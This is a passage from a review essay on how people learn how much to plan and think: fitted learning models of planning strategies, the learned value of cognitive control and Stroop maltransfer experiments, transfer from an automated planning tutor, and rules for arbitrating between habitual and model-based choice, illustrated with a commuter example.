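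He and Lieder pooled the 382 people from these two experiments and fitted 86 models. REINFORCE models fit best for an estimated 44% of people, and a model with no learning came second with 31%. Only 224 people had detectably changed how they planned. Among those, REINFORCE models fit best for 47%, no learning for 25%, value-of-computation models for 21% and mental habit for 7%.

No individual learning model accounted for more than about 10% of these people. Plain REINFORCE ranked first in the published paper, but in an earlier version, *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, the variant with pseudo-rewards ranked first. So the evidence that many people adjust their planning based on its results is much stronger than the evidence for any particular learning rule. A model without learning also best describes a quarter of the people who visibly changed, which suggests that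 all the rules are incomplete.

### Finding an unfamiliar strategy

Learning to choose among known strategies does not explain where new ones come from. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder) presents a maze whose best strategy people were unlikely to know in advance. Only one of its three branches began with a gain, and the two ends of that branch were worth +50 and −50 points. Each click deducted 1 point near the start, 3 in the middle and 30 at the ends.

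The best strategy is to find the right branch using clicks that deduct few points, then give up 30 points to inspect one of its ends. If that end holds −50, the other must hold +50. Choosing between the ends blindly yields zero on average, while inspecting one guarantees 50 points, a net gain of 20 after the deduction. A player who had learned to avoid clicks with large deductions would never discover this strategy.

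Of the 349 people analysed, 0.79% used the best strategy on the first of 120 trials and 28.57% used it on the last. Most people failed to find it, even though the instructions had told them what score it could achieve and they knew they could do better. The maze's rules never changed, so a learned way of planning can fall well short of the best one even when the environment stays the same.

Among the learning models, REINFORCE best described an estimated 61% of people, the mental habit model 39% and the bandit model less than 1%. The bandit model was at a disadvantage because its 79 strategies included a close approximation to the best strategy but not the best strategy itself.

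In the mental habit model, people repeat the planning steps they have taken most often, whatever the results. If this is right, the amount a person plans can become a habit that no longer depends on how well it works. But He and Lieder suspect that the model fitted some people best even though they had learned in a different way. Of the 121 people it fitted best, 21 had inspected every location early on, worked out how the maze was built, and abruptly switched to the best strategy. From then on their behaviour barely changed, which made it look habitual. None of the models can learn this suddenly, and when He and Lieder fitted them to people's clicks, they all reached the best strategy more slowly than people did.

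He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, tried to close this gap by adding pseudo-rewards, a personal like or dislike of effort, and a direct calculation of what stopping would earn. None of the additions made the model as fast as people. The people best described by the stopping calculation clicked 0.43 times per trial, compared with 1.70 for everyone else, and scored about 5 points less. The calculation may have led them to stop too early, or the model may simply fit people who rarely click.

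### Paid clicks and unchanging mazes

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that charging for clicks may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024), in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, argue that having to click probably makes people plan differently than they would in everyday life. They let 28 people plan by looking instead, showing each amount only while the player looked at it. Before their first move, players looked at each location one step away an average of 1.55 times, compared with 0.26 times for each of the most distant locations. They earned 75% of the possible reward, barely more than the 73% available to someone who considers only the next step.

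In Mouselab, by contrast, many people learn to inspect the end points first. The method alone may not explain this difference, because the eye-tracking game also had a 15-second limit, a new layout on every trial, and distant locations that held no larger amounts than near ones. *Metacognitive reinforcement learning* (2025), a dissertation from the University of Tübingen, describes a replication of the main findings in a more naturalistic planning task.

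A click in Mouselab also always reveals accurate information, as each look did in Kemtur and colleagues' game, but planning from memory can mislead. Mouselab therefore measures how people learn to seek reliable information, which is the most favourable case for planning.

People clearly can learn to stop planning where it helps little. The larger gap in the evidence is whether they start again when planning becomes more useful. To test this, researchers have to move trained people into a new situation, as experiments on the learned value of control have done. In the experiment on the amount of planning, each person stayed in one version for all 35 trials. Players with small amounts learned to click rarely, but none of them then moved to a maze with large amounts. The final trials in Krueger and colleagues' experiment removed the delays but left the game the same, and the researchers left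 transfer and retention to future work.

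## How learned effort carries over to new situations

Researchers who study mental effort have let people learn how much they gain from effort in one setting and then moved them to another. Most of these experiments use tasks simpler than planning so the researchers can control exactly when effort helps.

### The learned value of control

The Stroop task is a standard measure of mental effort. A person sees a colour word, such as RED printed in green, and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that "red" comes to mind first, and holding it back takes effort, which psychologists call *cognitive control*. When the word and the ink match, reading gives the right answer and control helps little.

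How do people learn when control is worth the effort? They cannot work it out afresh each time, because they have to stop an impulse before they act on it. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that the brain stores a prediction instead. The *learned value of control* is a prediction, from features of the situation, of how much mental effort will pay there. For a single kind of control, it is

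LVOC(s, c) = w₀ + Σₖ wₖ fₖ(s) + w_c c + Σₖ vₖ fₖ(s) c − cost(c) − w_T T

Here s is the situation and c is how much control the person exerts. Each feature fₖ(s), such as green ink, is 1 if present and 0 if not. The weights wₖ measure how good situations with that feature tend to be, and the weights vₖ measure how much the feature adds to the value of control. The weight w_c measures the value of control in general. The last two terms subtract the effort, which grows steeply with c, and the response time T. The terms w₀ and wₖfₖ do not depend on c, so they do not affect how much control the person chooses.

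After each trial, the learner compares what it earned with what it had predicted and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule. To choose how much control to exert, it draws two plausible sets of weights, averages them, and picks the amount with the highest predicted value. As Lieder and colleagues note, this kind of Bayesian updating is optimal in an environment that stays the same.

A learner that stores weights for features can respond to situations it has never encountered. Bugg and colleagues showed people pictures of animals with animal names printed over them. For some species the name was usually wrong, so people had to ignore it. They later did better at ignoring wrong names on new pictures of those species. When Lieder and colleagues simulated the experiment, the learned effort made responses 24 milliseconds faster when the name was wrong and only 3 milliseconds slower when the name was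 right and the effort was unnecessary.

Learned attention can also become outdated. In a visual search experiment, people looked for a letter that always appeared inside a green circle. When the experimenters then made the letter equally likely to appear in any circle, people kept looking at the green one first, which slowed them down whenever the letter was elsewhere. They lost the habit only gradually. Lieder and colleagues predicted this pattern without fitting any parameter to the data, but their model could not reproduce both the slow learning and the comparatively fast unlearning. They suggest adding a way to learn faster after detecting a change.

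### Why adding up features can fail

The method's weakness is that it adds the weights. Suppose checking the map takes the commuter 2 minutes and is useless on an ordinary day. When it snows, the council closes the hill roads, and on match days the police close the roads around the stadium. On either kind of day, checking saves her 12 minutes on average, a net gain of 10. On a snowy match day, though, the ring road is the only way through, so checking can't change her route and wastes 2 minutes.

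From separate experience of snow and matches, she would learn a baseline of −2, a weight of +12 for snow and a weight of +12 for a match. On her first snowy match day, her prediction for checking the map is

−2 + 12 + 12 = +22 minutes

The true value is −2. More experience would not let her find better weights. If b is the baseline and u and v are the weights for snow and a match, she needs b and b + u + v to be negative, because checking is useless on ordinary days and on snowy match days. She also needs b + u and b + v to be positive. This is impossible because both pairs add up to 2b + u + v, which can't be both negative and positive.

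Effort is worthwhile when one feature or the other is present, but not when both are, a pattern logicians call *exclusive or*. The learner can handle this only by storing an extra weight for the combination, here −24. She has no reason to store one until she has experienced some snowy match days.

### Choosing the harder task when the easier one pays

Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, built an experiment around this rule. Their 30 participants saw colour words whose ink never matched the word. On each trial, they pressed one of eight keys to either name the ink colour or read the word. Only one of these tasks earned points on a given trial, and participants had to learn which one from the colours and words on the screen.

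For the first 160 trials, the ink colour showed which task paid. Blue ink, for example, might mean that naming paid, while another colour meant that reading paid. For the next 160 trials, the word was the cue instead, so RED might mean naming and GREEN might mean reading. Cue colours appeared only with neutral words, and cue words only in neutral colours, so people never saw two cues together.

The last 200 trials combined the cues in new ways. Naming the ink color still earned points if a stimulus had exactly one naming cue, such as GREEN in blue ink, but reading the word earned points if it had two, such as RED in blue ink. To keep people trying until the end, each correct choice now earned 10 points instead of 5, with 200 points worth a dollar.

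Three groups of ten people had the same training but met different mixtures of stimuli in the transfer trials:

| Stimulus in the transfer trials | Task that paid | 0% group | 20% group | 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One naming cue and one reading cue | Naming | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Two naming cues | Reading | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two reading cues | Reading | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral colour and word | Naming | 50% | 30% | 0% |
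| Neutral colour and word | Reading | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Naming therefore paid on half of the transfer trials in every group, but the groups differed in how often people saw a single naming cue that had the same meaning as in training.

Someone who adds up the cues would name the colour when there are two naming cues, and more confidently than when there is one. People tended to make this mistake. The odds that they chose naming when reading was rewarded were nearly twice as high with two naming cues as with neutral stimuli. The odds also rose by about 3% for each extra percentage point of single-cue trials, making them roughly four and a half times as high in the 50% group as in the 0% group. Groups with more single-cue trials also earned less per minute. All groups improved over the 40 trials with two naming cues, but the error remained common to the end.

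*Maltransfer* means carrying a learned level of effort into a situation where it lowers reward. Here, people overexerted themselves by choosing the harder task when the easier one, reading, would have been rewarded. Laziness or fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since either would have pushed them towards reading.

Errors also rose with exposure, by about 3% per percentage point, on the neutral trials where reading was rewarded, even though these trials shared no colour or word with the single-cue trials. The original model did not predict this. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce it only after the fact, by letting the model learn the general value of control faster than the value attached to each feature. Some of what people carried over was therefore a general readiness to name colours. The comparison within each person between stimuli with two naming cues and neutral stimuli is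 better evidence for carry-over through particular cues.

The groups also faced different learning problems. In the 0% group, every cue from training now meant reading, whatever it appeared with, so people could relearn the cues one at a time. Only the other two groups had to cope with the exclusive-or rule, which would lead many kinds of learner to make more errors. But Bustamante and colleagues ruled out two simple kinds, because their model fitted far better than a learner that switches task after every unrewarded choice, and better than one that links colours and words directly to keys.

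It is also unclear how much harder naming was than reading. The keys had coloured stickers, and people had practised by matching coloured nonwords to them, which may have made naming easier than it is when people answer aloud. Reading was still much stronger than naming in the best-fitting model, where evidence built up at a rate of 3.22 for reading and 1.32 for naming.

People can probably do more than add up features. Bustamante and colleagues think that their participants improved because they slowly learned what the combination of cues meant, and acknowledge that 320 trials with single cues may have encouraged them to treat the cues separately. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, found that such habits depend on experience. Their participants moved around a grid, learning what the keys did and which goal held the reward. They expected a key layout and a goal to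 go together in new settings if the two had always done so before, and otherwise treated them as separate. Participants did not have to decide how hard to think, but the results suggest that varied training could make people quicker to notice that a combination is special.

### The weaker evidence for too little effort

The opposite error matters more for the question of planning too little, but there is less evidence for it. In a Stroop experiment by Krebs and colleagues, people earned money for naming some ink colours but not others. They became faster and more accurate with the rewarded colours. The words never predicted money, yet people did worse when the word named a rewarded colour that didn't match the ink. If green ink was rewarded, for example, the word GREEN printed in another colour was especially distracting.

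Bustamante and colleagues explain this with simulations of the learned value of control. When the word GREEN appears in green ink, reading it gives the right answer and earns the money, so effort brings little benefit. The model learns that effort is less worthwhile when the word GREEN is present, then applies this to GREEN in another colour, where effort is needed. This underexertion has the same cause as the overexertion in their own experiment, because in both cases the model attaches a value to one feature and applies it to a combination where it is wrong.

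The explanation fits the data, but so do others. The word GREEN might be distracting simply because green had become important. Bustamante and colleagues also point out that people generally prefer less demanding tasks, so too little effort could reflect motivation rather than learning. They therefore designed their own experiment to produce too much effort.

Even the clearer result, from the Stroop experiment, comes from a task that differs from planning, because naming a colour doesn't require working out where an action leads. The harder task in that experiment was also the wrong one, so trying harder earned nothing. By contrast, a commuter who plans unnecessarily will usually still take a good road and lose only the time she spent planning. A learned willingness to make an effort could therefore carry over in the same way in both cases but do much less harm in the commuter's.

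### A carry-over test with planning

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether learned effort carries over using a game that measures planning. They adapted it from a game in which Kool and colleagues had found that people who planned more earned more. Each trial shows one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. At either planet, an alien gives the player 0 to 9 pieces of treasure. The amounts change gradually, so players have to keep track of which planet is better.

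Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair and finds plenty of treasure on the red planet. She can repeat her choice if the same pair comes up again, but if the other pair comes up, she has to work out which of those ships goes to the red planet. A player who uses only cached values learns about each ship separately, so finding treasure with a ship from the first pair doesn't help her choose from the other.

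Held and colleagues used this to make planning more or less useful without telling the participants. Of the 140 students they analysed, 69 first played 125 trials in which the same pair came up again 80% of the time, while the other 71 played 125 trials in which the pair changed 80% of the time. Both groups then played 125 test trials in which the pair changed half the time. All the students had learned beforehand which ship flew where, so those who relied on cached values in the test did not do so because they didn't know the routes.

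The researchers fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value for each ship:

Q = w × Q_planned + (1 − w) × Q_cached

The weight w ranges from 0, when the player relies entirely on the cache, to 1, when the player relies entirely on planning. In the test trials, it averaged 0.67 for people who had trained with repeating pairs and 0.79 for those who had trained with changing pairs. The difference was modest (d = 0.4). It was significant at the 1% level in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.02. People who had trained with repeating pairs were also more likely to stick with the same ship regardless of reward.

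A more direct analysis of the choices did not confirm the difference. Held and colleagues ran a regression on whether people returned to a planet after it gave a larger or smaller reward than they expected. The last result should affect someone who plans equally whichever pair comes up next, but should affect someone who relies on cached values mainly when the same pair returns. Across all players, the last result mattered more when the pair repeated. The researchers had predicted a larger effect in the repetition group, but the estimated group difference was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to 0.035.

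The regression uses only whether the last result was better or worse than expected, while the fitted model uses the size of every reward and the full sequence of earlier choices. The model could therefore detect a difference that the regression misses. Held and colleagues also ran the regression on choices simulated from their fitted model and got results close to the real ones, which suggests that the two findings are compatible. Still, the choices alone do not show that people carried over a tendency to plan, and that conclusion depends on the model accurately describing how they chose.

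If the fitted weights are right, people who trained where planning was less useful went on to plan less in a new mixture of trials, as expected if they had learned a metacontrol policy. They still leaned towards planning, with a fitted weight of 0.67. Without a third group that trained with an even mixture, it is unclear whether repetition discouraged planning, change encouraged it, or both.

It is also unclear whether planning less lowered anyone's score, because Held and colleagues did not compare the points the groups earned in the test. Beforehand, they had simulated 500 players in each training version. In the version where the pairs mostly changed, simulated players with a higher planning weight earned more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so planning accounted for about 3% of the variation in earnings. In the version where the pairs mostly repeated, there was no reliable link. The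 test trials fell between the two, so a drop in planning weight from 0.79 to 0.67 probably made little difference to anyone's score. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of carry-over but none of maltransfer.

The players may not have been planning in the strict sense either. Someone who finds treasure on the red planet could immediately raise the value they assign to both ships that fly there, then later pick the ship with the higher value without looking ahead. Held and colleagues suggest using brain imaging, or asking people, to tell this strategy apart from planning.

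### Carrying over a strategy from a tutor

Carry-over can help as well as harm. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built an automated tutor to teach people a good planning strategy, then tested whether they used it elsewhere. They trained people on the spider maze, where the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes. The best strategy was to inspect the ends first and stop inspecting as soon as one showed the highest possible amount.

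The tutor gave people feedback on how they planned. After a poor click or a move made too soon, it showed what the person should have inspected and made them wait. Worse mistakes brought longer waits, up to 42 seconds for moving without planning at all. One comparison group got similar feedback on its moves but not on its clicks, and another practised without feedback. The scores below run from 0 for choosing a route at random to 100 for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

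| Test after training | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Flight routes, straight afterwards | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight routes, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The flight task was longer and dearer than the maze. Routes had five steps instead of three, and each look deducted three times as much. But the largest amounts still lay at the end, and people could carry their strategy over almost unchanged. A day's delay did not weaken the advantage. (Different people took the immediate and the delayed test, so the higher score a day later does not mean that anyone improved overnight.)

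The road trip looked quite different. People had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport, typing city names into a search engine to see hotel prices while an internet café charged them by the second. Airport cities had by far the most variable prices, so it again made sense to check the ends of the routes first. Nearly everyone trained by the tutor was doing this by the end of training, but on the road trip they did so only 46.3% of the time. The figure was 39.4% both for people who had practiced on the mazes without feedback and for those who had received feedback on their moves, and 23.5% for people who had watched a video about planning instead. The tutor's advantage was small over practice without feedback (d = 0.18) and not significant over feedback on moves.

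Even this estimate may overstate how well the strategy would carry over in everyday life. Before the road trip task, Callaway and colleagues asked people to say what they had learned and how it might help them plan a road trip. The researchers regard their estimate as an upper limit, partly because both tasks were in the same online session and people could guess that they were related.

In a further experiment, participants also kept using the strategy in an environment where it was neither especially good nor especially bad. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the tutor taught people a particular way of planning without giving them much insight into why it worked. They add that people find it hard to tell where the strategy is useful, and that this problem needs to be solved before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

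This resembles a stale cache, except that people stored a way of planning instead of an action. It does not show that they learned the wrong amount of planning, because a person can inspect the wrong end of every route and still spend plenty of effort on it. The tutor mainly changed where people looked first, and Callaway and colleagues attribute the better scores to a cleverer strategy rather than harder thinking.

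It is also unclear how much of this people learned by trial and error. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues separated the waits from the advice. People who got both scored 87.5 on the maze, compared with 75.8 for people who got neither. Those who got only waits scored 77.7 and those who got only advice scored 71.8, and neither score differed reliably from the score without feedback. People seem to have needed some explanation along with the wait, which everyday delays, such as losing half an hour at a closed bridge, rarely provide.

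### Rewarding effort itself

If people learn a general value for effort, as the errors on neutral Stroop trials suggest, then paying them to try hard at one task might make them try harder at another. *Learned industriousness* (1992) reviewed research on animals and people and proposed that when effort repeatedly leads to reward, the feeling of effort becomes rewarding in itself. Effort then becomes less unpleasant, so people should be more willing to make it in unrelated tasks.

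Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this by rewarding adults for effort, then letting them choose between easier and harder tasks without the reward. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, summarise the results as limited evidence that people chose harder tasks once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the effect spread to an unrelated task. A general preference for effort therefore looks much less dependable than carry-over between closely related tasks, such as the maze and the flight routes.

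People may come to enjoy effort more without choosing more of it. In *The pleasure of effort*, researchers measured electrical activity in a muscle used for smiling. Participants who had earned rewards for effort showed more of this activity after working on a later, unrewarded task, especially when the problems were hard. The activity also rose with the pleasure they reported from solving difficult problems. These measures show how people felt after making an effort, but not whether they would choose to make it.

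## What could tell a learner to start planning again

A learner that stopped planning because the gains weren't worth the effort will start again only if new information changes that judgement. It may still plan now and then and see what it gains. It may become less certain of its cached values, or get unexpected outcomes. Someone may also tell it that the world has changed.

### The reward from occasional planning

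The most direct test is to plan once in a while and see what happens. Take the learner from the earlier example, which stored a value of −0.8 for planning in a stable environment and now faces one where planning is worth +1.4. Suppose that each time it plans, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what planning gained. After n such episodes, the estimate is

1.4 − 2.2 × 0.9ⁿ

This is −0.04 after four episodes and +0.10 after five. If the learner still plans on a random 5% of trials, five episodes take about 100 trials. On the other 95, it gives up an average of 1.4 points per trial, or 133 in total.

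The opposite error is planning too much. Suppose a learner trained in changeable conditions has a stored value of +1.4, but the true value has dropped to −0.8. Its estimate after n episodes is −0.8 + 2.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below zero after ten episodes. Because it plans on every trial, this takes ten trials and loses 8 points. Planning too little therefore takes half as many episodes to correct here as planning too much, but ten times as many trials.

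These figures assume that every episode has the average outcome, that planning always finds the right action, and that the environment changes only once. They also assume that the learner can tell how much planning helped, which is often the hardest assumption to meet. A commuter who plans a new route and arrives after 35 minutes does not find out how long her usual route would have taken that morning.

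Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general pattern the *hot stove effect*. Learners who repeat whatever has worked tend to drop options that look worse at first than they are, and then get no evidence to correct the mistake. Someone burnt by a hot stove may stay away from cold ones too. In learned helplessness, a harsher example, an animal that could not escape electric shocks later accepts shocks it could escape. Boureau and colleagues link this to the running estimate of how much one's actions affect the outcome.

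Bad luck can have the same effect without any change in the environment. Suppose the cache is wrong on 32.5% of trials, so that planning is worth +0.3 on average, and the learner's estimate is exactly right. Each time it plans, it has a net gain of 3 points or a net loss of 1. Three useless plans in a row lower its estimate to −0.05, and the chance of this in any three trials is 31%. The learner then stops planning, apart from its occasional checks. A lucky run can also make a learner plan when it shouldn't, but that learner keeps planning and so soon corrects its estimate.

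A learner can develop this bias without giving up planning altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true value is zero, and its results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative in 58.7% of cases. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more results, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more.

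Denrell proves that the bias also affects learners that update at a constant rate, like the one in the example. The bias disappears as results accumulate, and learners who use Bayes' rule correctly are right on average across all the options they might face. But when results and prior beliefs follow bell curves, most of these Bayesian learners end up with estimates below the prior average. So a learner might undervalue planning even before any change, because it plans less when planning looks poor.

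Denrell and March find that slower learning reduces the bias but makes learners persist with options that really are poor. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the learner whose estimate was +0.3 would stop planning only after 27 useless plans in a row, which almost never happens. But slower learning also delays recovery after a change. The learner with the outdated value of −0.8 would need 45 planning episodes, or about 900 trials, to correct it.

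Which error lasts longer also depends on what the learner stores. The learner described so far stores a single number for what planning adds. A learner like the one Kool and colleagues propose keeps a separate average for each way of deciding. Suppose the right action earns 4 points and the wrong one earns nothing. In stable conditions, using the cache earns 3.8 points per trial, and planning earns 3 after a deduction for planning. When the cache starts failing on 60% of trials, its earnings fall to 1.6, which the learner can detect without planning. The stored average for the cache drops below planning's 3 points after five trials using the cache.

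For this learner, the lasting error is planning too much. If conditions become stable again, it has to try the cache to discover that it now earns 3.8. It needs ten tries, which take about 200 trials at a rate of one in 20. Storing separate averages protects against planning too little only when the old action starts to earn less. If the stakes rise tenfold and the cache is wrong on 5% of trials, the cache earns 38 points and planning earns 39. The learner's cached choices then earn more than ever, while its stored value for planning is still 3. Correcting that value takes 35 planning episodes, or about 700 trials.

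Either kind of storage could explain why the players whom Held et al. trained with repeating pairs seemed to plan less afterwards.

### Uncertainty about the cache

A learner could also plan when it is unsure of its cached values, without first measuring how much reward planning brings. Daw and colleagues proposed the best-known rule of this kind. The planning system and the cached system each estimate the value of every action, along with a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty, and the learner uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

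Early in training, planned values have lower variance than cached values, because one new experience immediately affects the planned value of every action that could lead to the same situation, but spreads through the cached values only gradually. Both variances fall with practice, but each step of the search still adds some error to the planned values. In simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then collects food from a tray, the cached value eventually had the lower variance for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. The planned value kept the lower variance for going to the tray, which is one step away. Planned values also kept the lower variance when the rat could work for two different foods in two different ways, because the same amount of experience was spread over more actions.

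The cache therefore looks most certain after long practice at a single routine. Neither variance falls to zero, because the learner in the model expects that the world may change and gives old observations less weight. Daw and colleagues expect frequent surprises to favour planning, because surprises reduce the amount of relevant experience the cache can use.

Keramati and colleagues add the size of the possible improvement and the time that planning takes. Their learner plans to evaluate an action when

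expected gain from knowing its true value > average reward per unit of time × planning time

The expected gain from planning depends on the spread of the cached values, as in Russell's formula. It is large when the plausible values of two actions overlap.

Suppose the commuter is new in town. She expects 20 minutes by the bridge and 35 by the ring road, but her estimate for the ring road follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Finding out the true time would save her 2.6 minutes on average, so it is worth spending two minutes with a map. Once the standard deviation falls to 10 minutes, the expected saving is about 18 seconds, so she stops looking. At 3 minutes, it is far below a thousandth of a second.

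Closing the bridge overnight changes none of these numbers, because they summarise her past drives and she has not yet driven to the barrier. Her cached values are least accurate that morning, but their estimated uncertainty is at its lowest.

In a simulation of the rat experiments, Keramati and colleagues gave their learner either 40 or 240 training trials before making the food unpleasant. After 40 trials, the learner was still planning, and it immediately pressed the lever less. With 240 trials, it had stopped planning after about 100, and at first it kept pressing. Two changes later led it to plan again. Without food, the cached value of pressing drifted towards that of the alternative, which made the choice less clear. The average reward also fell, so the learner gave up less reward by taking time to plan.

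The model behaves similarly when a rule changes without warning. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of two symbols. When the rule reversed, they took longer to start responding, then sped up again as they mastered the new rule. Their movements took no longer, which Keramati and colleagues interpreted as a sign of extra thought rather than general hesitation. The model also slowed down, but only after enough errors had made it uncertain about its cached values.

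If two actions are about equally good, a learner stays uncertain about which is better however long it practises, because their plausible values keep overlapping. In the simulations, a learner with two equally valuable foods was still planning after 240 trials and adapted immediately when one of them lost its value. A commuter with two routes of similar length might therefore keep checking the map, while one with a clear favourite stops. Keramati and colleagues predicted this contrast but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

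Under Daw and colleagues' rule, planning can also take over because the planner becomes more certain. They suggest this as a reason rats sometimes have to taste a food in its unpleasant state before they stop working for it, since tasting makes the planner more certain of the food's value. This can't happen under Keramati's rule, which depends only on the cache. A learner could also respond to how unfamiliar a situation looks, as artificial agents do when they measure disagreement among several networks, but the junction near the commuter's home looks the same as ever.

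### Errors in prediction

Calculating a full variance for every action takes a lot of computation, which is a drawback in a rule meant to save effort. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed a less demanding rule based on how reliable each system's recent predictions have been.

For the cache, the learner keeps track of the size of its reward prediction errors, the δ of the learning rule. For planning, it tracks *state prediction errors*, which measure how surprising the next situation was. If the learner gave the situation it reached a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents*, set out how these reliabilities shift the weight on planning, P:

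α = A₁ / (1 + exp(B₁ × reliability of the cache))

β = A₂ / (1 + exp(B₂ × reliability of planning))

P ← P + α(1 − P) − βP

Weight moves from the cache to planning at rate α, which rises as the cache becomes less reliable, and back at rate β, which rises as planning becomes less reliable. If both rates stay constant, the weight on planning, P, settles at α / (α + β).

For example, suppose A₁ and A₂ are 1 and B₁ and B₂ are 3. If the cache's reliability is 0.9 and planning's is 0.5, the weight on planning settles at 26%. If a run of bad surprises cuts the cache's reliability to 0.2, the weight on planning rises to 66%.

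A closed bridge would probably cause both kinds of error, because the commuter arrives late and also reaches a barrier where her mental map shows a road. If the reliability of planning falls to 0.2 as well, the weight on planning settles at 50% instead of 66%. The rule thus gives planning less weight after a change of layout than after a change of goal, at least until she corrects her map. That is sensible if the map has other mistakes, but if the bridge was the only one, she makes too little use of a map that is otherwise accurate.

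Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, varied how predictable the next situation was. Their 24 participants made two successive choices to win coloured tokens. In some blocks, a choice led to its usual destination 90% of the time, and in others it was equally likely to lead to either of two destinations. The second choice offered either two or four options. People planned more when they had four options, unless the destinations were also unpredictable, in which case they fell back on cached values. The researchers had expected more options to discourage planning, so the results only partly supported their prediction.

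Brain imaging adds some support for the rule. Lee and colleagues found that activity in a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems, and Kim and colleagues found the same. Ding's doctoral thesis reports that three types of prediction error guide the choice between the systems. But activity that tracks reliability could also result from the choice between systems rather than cause it.

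The rule has two weaknesses as a way to detect change. First, it cannot distinguish a stale cache from a noisy world. If the commuter's drive varies by half an hour with the traffic, her prediction errors are large every day, and she may plan too much even if the bridge is still the best route on average. Daw and colleagues' variance avoids this problem in principle, because it measures the learner's uncertainty about the average rather than the variation in single outcomes.

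The more serious weakness is that prediction errors appear only after the learner has acted, and some changes produce none. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that cuts the ring road from 35 minutes to 12. The bridge still takes 20 minutes each morning, as the commuter expects, so her cache looks reliable even though the ring road would save her 8 minutes a day. Keeping a separate average for each way of deciding would not reveal the change either, because her cached choices turn out as well as before.

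If her uncertainty about routes she no longer drives grows with time, it might eventually prompt her to check them, but this could take a while. Under Keramati's rule, with her stored averages, the standard deviation for the ring road would have to reach about 18 minutes before a two-minute check seemed worthwhile.

### Notice of a change

A radio bulletin about the tunnel could reach the commuter before she loses more time. This kind of notice is the only one of these signals that can arrive before the learner has acted or planned. But the learner also has to connect the notice to the decision about whether to plan.

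The best evidence that people can do this comes from *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2017), where players saw the stakes at the start of each trial. When the reward was five times the usual amount, players planned more in the newer spaceship game (98 players), where planning earned more reward, but not in the older game (100 players).

In the newer game, the median weight on planning was 0.65 on ordinary trials and 0.87 on high-stakes trials, a modest but reliable increase (d = 0.32, p = 0.002). The 25th percentile was about zero on ordinary trials and 0.48 on high-stakes trials. In the older game, the medians were 0.17 and 0.31, but the average change was close to zero (d = 0.05, p = 0.63).

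Players of the older game had noticed the stakes. When more was at stake, people in both games were more consistent in choosing the option they valued more highly, and by the same amount (d = 0.40).

A simpler analysis of the newer game, based on whether people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, also showed more planning at high stakes, but no matching fall in the use of cached values. The method may have been unable to detect such a fall. When Kool et al. ran it on 100 simulated data sets in which the balance did shift toward planning, it detected the rise in planning in 99 but the change in the use of cached values in only 9.

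The earlier formula shows why this is sensible. If the cache is wrong on 10% of trials, planning corrects all its errors, each correction gains 4 points, and planning deducts 1 point per trial, then planning is worth 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6 points per trial. With five times the stakes, each correction gains 20 points, so planning is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = +1. If planning corrects nothing, as in the older game, it is worth −1 at either level of stakes.

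Rules based on uncertainty or reliability don't easily explain this result because, as Kool and colleagues point out, multiplying the reward doesn't change the accuracy of either system's predictions. Multiplying the expected gain by five could make Keramati's rule fit, but the rule would then probably predict more planning in the older game too.

The experiments show that people can adjust their planning at once in response to a cue, but not that they would notice when a cached choice was out of date. The cue appeared on every trial, the players knew what it meant, and it indicated how much a good choice was worth, not whether their old choice was still good.

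Kim and colleagues' experiment is closer to a change of goal, because each token's value changed from trial to trial and the screen showed it beforehand. People's choices showed that they did not rely only on cached values, and those who switched sensibly when the goal changed chose better overall. But the frequent announcements may have stopped them from forming a habit, unlike a commuter who hears about a closed bridge perhaps once in ten years.

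How much practice a learner has had may affect whether new information makes it start planning again. In reaction-time experiments that Keramati and colleagues discuss, people were told which key went with which symbol before they started. They answered accurately from the first trials, but took longer when there were more symbols to choose from. After long training, the number of symbols no longer affected their speed. In Keramati's model, this happens because the learner plans from the instructions while its cached values are still uncertain, then relies on those values later. The same instructions would have little or no effect in the model if they were given after long training.

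The learner also has to know what a cue means. A learner that stores a value for each feature can respond to familiar roadwork signs, but it has no stored value for a sign it has never seen. It could work out that the sign implies the route has changed, but that requires some of the thinking it has learned to skip.

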